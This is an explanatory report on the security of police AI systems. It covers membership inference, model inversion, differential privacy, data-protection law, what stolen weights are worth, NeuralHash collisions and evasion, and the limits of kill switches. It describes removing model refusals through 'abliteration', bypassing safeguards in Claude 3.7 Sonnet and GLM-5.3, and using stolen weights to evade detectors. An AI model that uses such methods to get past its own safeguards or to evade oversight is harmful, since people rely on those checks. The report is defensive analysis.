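A dataset can leak even if nobody steals it, because a trained model keeps traces of its training examples. Someone who can query the model, or who has stolen its weights, can sometimes recover part of this information.

#### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must then say which kind of record it is, which random guessing would get right half the time.

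The templates a face recognition model produces from several pictures of one person are usually more similar if that person was in the training data. An attacker with several photographs of someone can therefore look for signs that the person was included by running the photographs through the model and calculating the average similarity of the templates. The attacker needs to see the templates, but not the model's weights.

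Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 face recognition models to measure this effect. They calculated how often a random person from the training set scored higher than a random person outside it. Guessing would give 50%. The table covers the models trained longest.

| People in the training set | Best single measure | Four measures combined |
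|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99–100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 98–99% | 99–100% |
| 50,000 | 79–86% | 85–92% |
| 100,000 | 64–73% | 68–80% |

The combined figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers trained the program that combines the measures on people whose membership they already knew. They also found that comparing members with non-members from a different collection makes the attack look more effective than it is, because profile views and poor image quality also spread the templates out. The table avoids this problem by taking both groups from WebFace4M.

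A commercial face matcher trained on hundreds of thousands of people therefore reveals little about any one of them. A model that a police force trained on a few thousand of its own suspects could well reveal who they were, although the study did not test models first trained on a larger collection. The harm also depends on what the collection is. A man could be killed if a gang learned that his face was in a collection of informers, whereas finding it in a collection from the internet would tell the gang almost nothing.

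#### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion produces a picture of what the model has learned about a person. It works best on a model that matches photographs to a fixed list of names. The attacker starts with a computer-generated face and uses the weights to calculate which small changes would raise the model's confidence score for, say, person 212. He makes those changes and repeats the process until the face resembles person 212. The result is usually a typical likeness, not a copy of any one photograph.

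Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran this attack on a model trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. A separate recognition program identified the intended person in 82.3% of the reconstructed faces. They then changed how the attack measured its progress and made its first steps ten times larger, raising the identification rate to 96.9%. On a second collection, CelebA, the same changes raised the rate from 45.9% to 69.5%.

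They also tested training methods meant to prevent inversion. NegLS seemed to cut the success rate on FaceScrub to 10.5%, but the adapted attack reached 69.2%. Against Trap-MID, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 40.1% to 87.3%. The defences had mostly worked against one version of the attack, and a thief can try others.

The percentages depend on which program checks the reconstructed faces. For one model, the usual program recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a program trained in a different way recognised 90.1% of the same pictures. The results don't apply directly to police face search software, because the attack requires the model's weights and police software produces templates instead of names. But they show that stealing a model's weights can also be a way of stealing personal data.

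#### Recovering memorised examples

Some models repeat parts of their training data word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate large amounts of text. They used membership inference to pick out 1,800 passages that the model seemed to have memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some appeared in only one document there.

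Newer models can do this too. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported getting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out entire books almost word for word, after bypassing its safeguards. Popular books appear on the internet many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a witness statement that appears once would be harder to recover. But a force that trains a language model on its case files should assume that anyone who can query the model may sometimes get a passage from those files. A number-plate reader can't leak a photograph this way because it outputs only letters and digits.

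An attacker may also be able to combine these methods with tampering. Wang and Luan cite studies in which poisoning the training data made membership inference easier. Someone who can add a few records to a police dataset might therefore learn more about the people already in it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can influence a model. In the most common method, the training program caps each example's effect on the weights and then adds random noise. With enough noise, the finished model would be much the same without any one person's data.

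Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular person's data. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases when the limit fails, and the calculation below sets it to zero.

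Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a man was in the training data, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Any model he sees is at most e^ε times as likely to have come from data that includes the man as from data that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can therefore raise the odds to at most e^ε to 1. His certainty that the man was included can't exceed

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. At ε = 8 it is 2,981 ÷ 2,982, or 99.97%. Both percentages are lower for an attacker who starts with a suspicion of only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

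| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

Real attacks usually fall well short of these upper limits, so a developer who chooses ε = 8 may still get useful protection in practice, even though the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

Protection also depends on what the developer counts as one person's data. If the method protects single photographs at ε = 1, the guarantee for someone with ten photographs in the collection weakens to ε = 10. In a police collection, the people police have photographed most often get the weakest protection.

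#### What it costs in accuracy

In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, Samuelson (2026) trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits. Adding differential privacy with an ε of about 8 lowered its accuracy from 92.42% to 91.78%. Samuelson's company promotes a rival method, so he had no reason to understate the drop in accuracy. But recognising digits is an easy task, and an ε of 8 is a loose limit on privacy loss.

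Accuracy falls much more for harder tasks and stricter privacy limits. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind trained models to sort small photographs of animals and vehicles into ten categories. They got about 80% right at ε = 8 and about 57% at the stricter ε = 1, while ordinary training can exceed 95%. Developers can recover much of the loss by starting with a model already trained on public pictures and adding the noise only when they train it on private ones.

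The loss of accuracy is also uneven. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for groups with fewer examples, including darker-skinned people in a test on faces. The UK's face matcher already makes more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, so a police force would have to check that protecting the people in the training data more strongly did not cause others to be wrongly suspected more often.

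### Keeping less data, and keeping it apart

Organisations can't lose records they don't hold. After the European Data Protection Supervisor warned about errors with children's faces, Europol decided to exclude under-12s from its NeoFace Watch face recognition system. The drawback is that the system can't help identify missing children under that age.

Training on fewer people puts fewer at risk, but Öztürk and Marcel's results suggest that the model will reveal more about each of them. A force that needs a model for a small group may do better to start with one trained on public pictures and add only a few of its own examples. Training for less time also reduced the leak in their experiments, though stopping too early can make the model less accurate.

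Deleting old records limits what the next intruder can take, but it does not affect what a model has already learned from them or any copies a thief has made. To remove one person's influence reliably, the developer has to retrain the model without that person's data, which can be expensive for a large model. Quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, are meant to remove that influence by adjusting the existing weights. Öztürk and Marcel point out that membership inference can also serve as an auditing tool. Someone could use it to check whether a model still shows traces of a person whose data was deleted.

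Encryption protects stored training data as it does stored weights, but the computer normally has to decrypt the data to train on it. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer calculate with data that is still encrypted, but it needs far more storage and computing time. Samuelson cites CryptoNets, an early example, in which encrypting one picture of a digit increased its size from 784 bytes to 367.5 megabytes. Packing 4,096 pictures together reduced this to about 92 kilobytes each, still more than 100 times the original size. Confidential computing is usually more practical for training, if the force trusts the chip's maker.

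Federated training lets several police forces build a shared model without pooling their data. Each force trains the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. An intruder on the server won't find the training photographs but may find the weight changes. Researchers have reconstructed training photographs from such changes, especially when a change came from only a few examples.

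The forces can encrypt their contributions so that the server can read only the total, but then the server can't check whether any single contribution is poisoned. More people can also tamper with a federated model, because an insider at any force can corrupt that force's data.

### What the law requires of police and suppliers

In the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive covers personal data that police use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Each member state applies it through its own laws. Police may not keep more data than they need, and must set time limits for deleting it or reviewing whether they still need it. They may use biometric data to identify people only when strictly necessary.

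The directive also requires security that matches the risk. Police must prevent unauthorised people from reading, copying, changing or deleting data, and their systems must record who viewed or changed it. These duties address poisoning as well as theft, because a record of changes can show who added a suspicious picture.

The force must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A supplier that handles data for the police must tell the force about a breach without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the force must also warn them, though it may delay or withhold the warning to protect an investigation. It doesn't have to warn them if encryption has made the stolen data unreadable, which gives forces another reason to encrypt. The UK has kept similar rules for its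 police since leaving the EU.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies instead when police handle data for other purposes, such as managing their own staff. It also covers a supplier that uses pictures of people's faces to develop its own commercial product. A company can therefore fall under both laws, one for the records it stores for a police force and the other for the pictures it trains on. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems.

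Stealing a model's weights may itself count as a breach of personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous under the GDPR. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. By that reasoning, the theft of a model that sorts photographs by name could trigger the duty to report a breach, but the theft of a number-plate reader probably would not.

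In the United States, the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy sets minimum rules for anyone who handles information from the FBI's criminal justice databases, including the NCIC. Local police and their private contractors must use multi-factor login, encrypt data that leaves secure premises, run background checks on people with access, report security incidents and accept audits. Compliance is a condition of access, so the FBI can cut off an agency that breaks the rules. Because the policy is not a general privacy law, it may not cover data that a force collects itself, such as number plate sightings.

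The 72-hour limit and the CJIS reporting rule both depend on someone noticing the breach. If the force can't see a supplier's security logs, and the supplier misses a theft or keeps quiet about it, the force won't know there is anything to report.

### Whether protecting the data prevents copying

Locking up the data used to train an AI model also partly protects the model. Without examples, a rival can't train an abuse-image detector from scratch, and a thief who steals a finished detector will find it hard to update as new kinds of images appear. Controls on who can change the data also make it harder to plant a backdoor in the next version.

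But the finished weights already contain what the model learned, so a thief can run them without the training data. The thief may not need the original data to repair a damaged copy either, as Brown and colleagues' compression experiment showed. Model extraction also doesn't require the original data.

Stolen weights can also reveal training data, as the reconstructed faces show. A force that trains a model on sensitive records should therefore guard the weights as carefully as the records. If it locks its abuse images in offline storage but leaves the detector on a forgotten test server, a thief can still take a working detector.

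## What a stolen police system is worth to a criminal

A gang that stole the UK's face matcher would have a program that compares faces, and it could have downloaded another one for nothing. Cases like this support a general argument that the theft of AI models matters little:

1. The harm of a theft is what the thief can do afterwards minus what he could do already.
2. Capable models are freely available.
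3. So stealing one adds little.

Suppose a gang wants to identify the person in each of 1,000 photographs. If a free model can identify 900 of them and the stolen police model can identify 950, the theft adds 50 identifications. The other 900 are no reason to guard the police model, because the gang could have made them with the free one.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee makes a similar argument about the largest language models. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would struggle to match the prices of its developer, which has more chips and customers. A foreign state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind. He places a higher value on unreleased models.

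The subtraction is a sound way to measure harm, but it has to include people other than the thief. He may sell copies to other gangs or post the files publicly. A witness whose address leaks may have to move house even if nobody comes looking for them.

### What anyone can already download

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight language model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

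The gap has been wider in hacking. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months rests on GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks as the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. That was in October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

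A stolen closed model would therefore put a gang of hackers perhaps three to seven months ahead of the free models it could download, or further ahead if it stole the model before release. But the gang would also need computers that can run the stolen model, and the free models are cheap to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

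Refusals are a weak obstacle in open-weight models. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused a request. People now use this finding to remove refusals, a procedure called abliteration. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. The platform took down one that its maker had advertised for "offensive cyber", but left others by the same maker online.

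The figure of 6,500 is a count of labels, so it does not show how many of the models are useful for crime, but the added-harm argument requires only one capable model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says the procedure simply "turns a model into an answering machine", and people have lawful reasons to want one.

GLM-5.3 is capable enough to worry its competitors. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival model, but findings from elsewhere also give cause for concern. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of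 the browser for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

#### Free face recognition

Good face recognition models have been free for years. In 2019 Jiankang Deng and colleagues published ArcFace, a training method, and anyone can download models trained with it. The licences often allow only non-commercial research, but criminals can ignore that. Minchul Kim and colleagues published a later method, AdaFace, in 2022. In a hard public test of photographs and video frames, it recognised about 97% of matching pairs while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

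Whether that is good enough depends on how many faces the gang searches. Comparing one photograph with 10,000 others should produce about one false match, and comparing it with 19 million custody photographs at the same setting should produce about 1,900. A stricter setting would cut the false matches but miss more of the right people.

The best commercial software handles large collections better. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that when the leading algorithms searched good-quality portraits of 12 million people, they failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. NIST used easier pictures than the AdaFace test, so comparing the two results directly would exaggerate the difference. A gang with a few thousand faces to search would probably gain very little from the police model.

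### The hacking lessons Moonshot left out

Moonshot tried to limit the misuse of downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the model's training text and trial-and-error practice tasks, while keeping general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

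Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
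| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the rest of the new training had raised the score by about 57 points over the old version, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. People who are good at writing and testing code already have some of the skills needed to find its flaws, and the same seems to be true of models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had.

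Even after the cuts, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A criminal who found it too weak could use DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's cuts denied him very little.

Removing hacking material from the training data has one advantage over training a model to refuse. Abliteration can remove a model's refusals, but it can't add knowledge the model never learned. A seller on Hugging Face already advertises an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, but unless the seller has also trained it on hacking material, it should still have the gaps that Moonshot left. Those gaps also make the model less useful to honest users, including organisations trying to secure old software that gets little attention, which Moonshot argues open-weight models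 can help with.

### What a criminal can't download

The claim that capable models are free is well supported for general language models and fairly well supported for face matchers. A criminal could still gain a lot by stealing a police system, because it contains things that nobody offers for download.

One valuable part of a stolen police system is its reference database of faces, for which a gang can get only partial substitutes elsewhere. PimEyes, a commercial website, lets anyone search the internet for a face, but it finds only people whose pictures are on public web pages. Many American police forces publish arrest photographs, but British custody photographs are not public. A man who stays off social media may therefore appear only in the police database.

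Criminals could also learn from a police watch-list whom the police are looking for. A smuggler who found his car on the list would change cars, and one who didn't could carry on with more confidence. The whole list would be easy to steal because 10,000 number plates of seven characters each take up only about 70 kilobytes, less than a single photograph. But police keep adding and removing plates, so a copy would soon be out of date, and a gang would need lasting access more than a copy.

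The exact behaviour of a detector is also hard to obtain. Free models can flag nudity or suspicious payments, but an offender wants to know what the detector used against him will miss, and he can't learn that from a model that makes different mistakes. A surrogate may help if it matches the detector's behaviour closely enough.

#### Why a private copy helps

An offender who experiments on the real system leaves evidence each time. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of alerting someone. His chance of making 300 attempts unnoticed is

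0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. With an abuse-image detector, a single failed attempt could bring the police to his door.

A private copy removes this risk because he can run it on an offline computer, try as many inputs as he likes, and approach the real system only once he has found something that works. With the weights, he can also use a program to calculate how each part of an input raises or lowers the score, and so which small changes would matter most, instead of guessing. The detector's owner sees none of this and cannot tell how many people are doing it.

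An offender who tests a stolen copy in private can't be sure that the real system will respond the same way. The owner may have changed the model or its threshold since the theft, and may use other checks that the copy does not include.

### Apple's NeuralHash

Outsiders got this kind of private access to NeuralHash in 2021. That August, Apple announced that it would check the photos that American customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child abuse images. The phone would compute a hash of each picture and compare it with a list of hashes from NCMEC and other child protection organisations. Apple encrypted the list so customers couldn't read it. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple's staff would examine the matching pictures and report the customer.

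NeuralHash is a perceptual hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations, first turns the picture into 128 numbers. A second step turns these numbers into 96 bits. Each bit is a one or a zero that records which side of a dividing line the picture falls on. Most small changes leave the picture on the same side of all 96 lines, so the hash stays the same.

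Apple had already shipped the NeuralHash model in an iPhone operating system update the previous December, under a name that didn't reveal its purpose. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting the model and converting it to a standard format. Anyone with the right phone or Mac could then run it on any picture, as often as they liked.

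#### Collisions and evasion

Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, posted a picture of a dog and a patch of grey noise that had the same hash, which researchers call a collision. Anish Athalye, a computer scientist, then published a program that produced collisions on demand. Roboflow, a company that makes image-recognition tools, searched ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million pictures, and found two pairs of unrelated pictures that had the same hash by chance.

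Accidental collisions were not a serious problem for Apple's plan. Apple had tested 100 million pictures and found three false matches, so an innocent customer was extremely unlikely to reach the threshold of 30 matches. The threshold gave less protection against deliberate collisions, because an attacker could make 30 colliding pictures as easily as one and send them to an enemy.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) studied the extracted model more systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They produced collisions with only minor visible changes to a picture. They also demonstrated evasion, changing a picture so that its hash no longer matches. Some of their methods used the model's weights to calculate the change, while others were ordinary edits that required no knowledge of the model. They also found that a hash reveals some information about what is in the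 picture.

#### Apple's reply and the end of the plan

Apple told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the extracted model was a generic version that differed from the one it would use for iCloud. It also said that its servers would run a second, independent hash on the matching pictures, and that a person would then look at them.

Those checks deal with the worry about collisions fairly well. To frame someone, an attacker would first need a hash from the encrypted list, or an abuse image to compute one from. His 30 pictures would also have to fool a person and a second program he could not test beforehand. But the second program protects customers only while nobody outside Apple has a copy.

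The checks don't stop evasion, because a picture that evades NeuralHash on the phone never reaches them. An offender can do this without seeing the encrypted list, by changing his own pictures enough to alter their hashes.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, only partly because of the attacks on the model. Many critics feared that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of pictures, such as political ones. In a 2023 letter to a child protection group, Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to mass surveillance. The public never found out how the final version would have performed on the same tests.

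#### What later research found

An attacker may not need the weights of NeuralHash to evade it. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) reports that the hash changes in a nearly regular way as the picture changes. Someone who can only submit pictures and read their hashes can therefore work out how to evade the system. Guarding the weights alone thus gives less protection, though police can also hide the hashes by showing users only "match" or "no match", or nothing at all.

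Researchers disagree about how fragile these systems are. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) cites two later studies of attacks on image hashes. In 2024 Jordan Madden and colleagues tested NeuralHash alongside Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, which internet companies use to find abuse images, and found all three considerably more robust than earlier work had suggested. In 2025 Sophie Hawkes and colleagues used generative AI to reconstruct pictures from their hashes, and concluded that even attackers with little money could threaten tools that help victims get intimate images removed.

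If hashes can reveal pictures, a stolen hash list is more sensitive than it looks. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes keeping the hashes encrypted even during comparison, so a data leak would not expose them. That should make it much harder to produce a different picture whose hash matches a listed one. But an offender doesn't need the list to evade detection, because he starts from his own picture.

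Other researchers are trying to make existing hashes harder to evade without retraining them. A more tolerant hash could match unrelated pictures, so *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tested for this on pairs of unrelated pictures. NeuralHash produced no false matches before or after the change. The rate for another system, HybridHash, rose from 0.05% to 0.30%. At those rates, a service that made a million such comparisons would get 3,000 false matches instead of 500.

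### Three thefts compared

The added harm of a theft depends on what the criminal takes, what he could have used instead, and how long the advantage lasts.

| What he steals | Best alternative | What the theft adds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference database alone | Public photographs and paid face search | Names and records for people who may appear nowhere else | Decades for the faces |
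| Fraud or abuse-image detector | A surrogate, or guesswork | Unlimited private testing | Until the owner replaces it |
| Face model without its database | A free model | Slightly better matching | Until free models catch up |

Stealing the database does the most harm, followed by stealing the detector and then the face model alone. The order could change with the details of a case.

#### The face model

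Without the database, a gang can use the police model to check whether two photographs show the same person, but a free model does this nearly as well. The stolen copy is most useful for testing disguises. A man could photograph himself in a hat and glasses, compare the picture with his own custody photograph, and see how far the similarity score falls.

But he can't tell from the score alone whether the disguise would work. A search without a threshold might still rank him first if everyone else in the database resembled the probe even less. To find out, he would need the other photographs. He could also run the same tests on a commercial version, if it matched the one police use.

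The model is worth much more to someone who already has the stored templates but not the photographs. Templates made by one model usually don't work with another, so a free face matcher can't search them, but the police model can. This is a reason to keep the model and the templates on separate machines with separate passwords. The model would also be more dangerous if a force had trained it on photographs of its own suspects or informers, because membership inference might then expose them.

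#### The database

A gang that steals the photographs and their attached names can supply the missing software itself. It would run every picture through a free model to make its own templates. At 500 faces a second, which a good graphics card can plausibly manage, 19 million would take about ten and a half hours. The gang could then search them whenever it liked without anyone logging the searches, though it would get more false matches than the police do.

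A gang with a stolen police system might photograph a newcomer and learn that he had once been arrested under a different name. If he was a protected witness, he could be killed as a result. The gang could also look for people with something to lose, such as a teacher whom police had arrested twenty years ago and never charged, and threaten to tell their employers. Face recognition software that anyone can already download is good enough for both uses.

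The harm also grows with every copy the gang sells, because each buyer can search the database for different people. Some addresses and phone numbers will go out of date, but the faces stay useful.

A database of photographs that are already public would be worth much less to a criminal. Someone who stole arrest photographs that an American sheriff had posted online would mainly gain the convenience of having them in one place, unless the files included unpublished records.

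#### The detector

A stolen detector is worth less to a criminal than the database, mainly because its owner can replace it. Until the owner does, the theft can do a lot of damage. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* gives the example of a fraud detector, whose weights would show a thief how it recognises fraud and how he might evade it.

Suppose a bank calculates a score for each payment:

score = 0.8 × (amount in thousands of pounds) + 1.2 (if the recipient is new) − 3

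and blocks the payment if the score is above zero. A thief with the weights can calculate that a payment to a new recipient gets through up to £2,250. Without them, he could find the limit to within £100 by trying about seven payments between zero and £10,000 and halving the range each time, but the bank might freeze his account after the first refusal. Real detectors use hundreds of inputs, so searching blindly takes far longer and the weights save him more.

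The theft of an abuse-image detector would harm children. An offender could check which of his pictures the software would flag before he shared them or carried a phone across a border. If he escaped detection, he might go on abusing a child for years. There is also no good free substitute for the detector. There is a strong case for ranking it above the database, particularly if many police forces and internet companies use the same one.

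An offender who evades the detector can still be caught. Police also find offenders through tips, undercover work and other people's seized phones, and investigators who have the offender's device can look at the pictures themselves. The detector mostly affects which pictures they see first. Police can also run a second detector, trained differently, on a sample of the files the first one cleared.

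A force that knows about the theft can retrain the detector, change its threshold and recheck files the old version cleared. A slightly retrained model may keep many of the old mistakes, so the force should test the new version against inputs that fooled the old one. If the force doesn't notice the theft, it has no particular reason to do any of this, and the offender's copy will match the detector in use until the next routine update.

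## What a kill switch can and cannot stop

A police force can switch off its own abuse-image detector in seconds because it controls the server. But if an offender is running a copy on a laptop with no internet connection, the force has no way to switch that copy off remotely.

A kill switch is a way, set up in advance, to stop an AI system on command. Some kinds protect against thefts that others can't.

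### The kinds of switch

The owner of a hosted model can cut off all its users by stopping the program on the server. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful model may run on many computers at once, so there is no single switch to turn it off. Companies are therefore trying several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the programs responsible and shut down the computers those programs need.

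Revoking an account or a key is more precise, because everyone else can keep working. The owner also has to end open sessions, or an intruder may stay logged in after the password changes.

Software or a chip with an expiring licence stops working after a fixed period unless the owner renews the licence, so no one has to send a shutdown command. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

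The owner can also encrypt the weights file and give the key only to particular chips, so the file is useless on any other machine.

To wipe a device remotely, the owner sends a command, and the device deletes its files or the key that decrypts them. This works only if the device is switched on and connected, and the software that carries out the command is intact.

Cutting the power stops every program in a building, whether or not it has anything to do with AI.

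### Why a switch can't stop an offline copy

A kill switch works only through something the owner still controls, such as a server, an account or a chip that checks for a licence. It can't stop a copy on a criminal's own offline computer, because the owner controls nothing there.

Engineers who design kill switches accept that the switches have limits. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that revoking a stolen device can cut off its future updates and keys but can't recall weights that someone has already extracted. Petrie (2025) writes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

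In ordinary software, an expiring licence can't be relied on to make a stolen copy stop by itself, because the licence check is part of the code and a thief who controls the computer can delete it.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate an intruder in a client's network. Its maker, Fortra, vets customers, and its licence server gives each installation an identifying number that could help investigators trace a misused copy back to a customer. However, people who pirate the program usually alter this number, according to the security company NCC Group.

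Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and removed the licence check. In late 2020 someone posted what appeared to be its reconstructed source code, without the check, on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Users there copied it 172 times within 12 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alleged source code of penetration testing software Cobalt Strike published on GitHub* (2020). A researcher at the security company Sophos expected little immediate effect, because criminals were already using stolen copies. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that a cracked version of Brute Ratel, a rival tool, later leaked too.

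Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with the cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Fortra couldn't switch off the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, so it and its partners targeted the servers that attackers run to control infected computers. Hosting companies can disconnect these servers. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt them. In June 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led a week of action against 690 of the servers at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline.

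Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen on the internet had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. These are Fortra's own figures, and they can't include unused copies on criminals' disks.

Other companies' data suggest that the takedowns hurt criminals but did not drive them away from the tool. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* found that Cobalt Strike servers last for much less time than servers for Viper, another tool. But Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the attack-tool servers detected in 2025. Its share had fallen, partly because rival tools were growing and partly because Recorded Future had begun to track more of them.

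Takedowns could also work against a gang that sold access to a stolen language model over the internet, since the gang would need a server its customers could find. They wouldn't stop a gang from searching stolen police photographs on its own laptop, because that doesn't require a server.

### Weights that only approved chips can read

The argument about offline copies holds only if the thief can use the weights he steals. The owner could encrypt the weights before they leave the building where they were made, so that only approved chips can decrypt them.

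Confidential computing already lets the owner send the key only to a chip that has proved it is running the approved program. A short-lived key turns this into a kill switch. If the key expires after, say, a day, the chip must erase it and request another. If a thief steals the whole server, the owner refuses the next request and the server soon stops working.

This is the best answer to the argument, and much of the equipment already exists. Nvidia's version, which covers the graphics chips that run large models, protects the weights in the processor, in the graphics chip's memory and on the connections between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

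*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more drastic design that builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. There is no file to copy, but presumably the owner can't update the model without replacing the chip, and a thief who takes the chip has a working model.

#### Surrogates and insiders

A locked chip still has to answer queries, so an attacker can use the answers to train a surrogate model. The surrogate has new weights that the owner never encrypted, so it will run on any chip.

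The lock also depends on the people who control it. An engineer who trained the model may have an unencrypted copy. An administrator might add a gang's chips to the approved list, or approve a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. Requiring two people to approve such changes would help, as it does with exports.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test a model without holding a file that works elsewhere. Someone would still hold the decryption key. The paper presents this encryption as a way to delay or control a model's release, not as a complete safeguard.

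#### Flaws in the chips

The lock is only as reliable as the chip's signed statement about what it is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, its first of this type, derive their signing keys. Someone with that secret could make an unsafe machine look fully updated, and the owner's system might then send it the key to the weights.

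Attackers with physical access to the machine have more options. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, cites an attack called Battering RAM, in which researchers placed a cheap circuit board between the processor and its memory. Designers often don't claim to protect against this kind of attack. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, proposes a way to prove facts about a model running on protected chips, but excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Excluding them is reasonable for a system in a guarded data centre, but less so for one in a camera on a pole.

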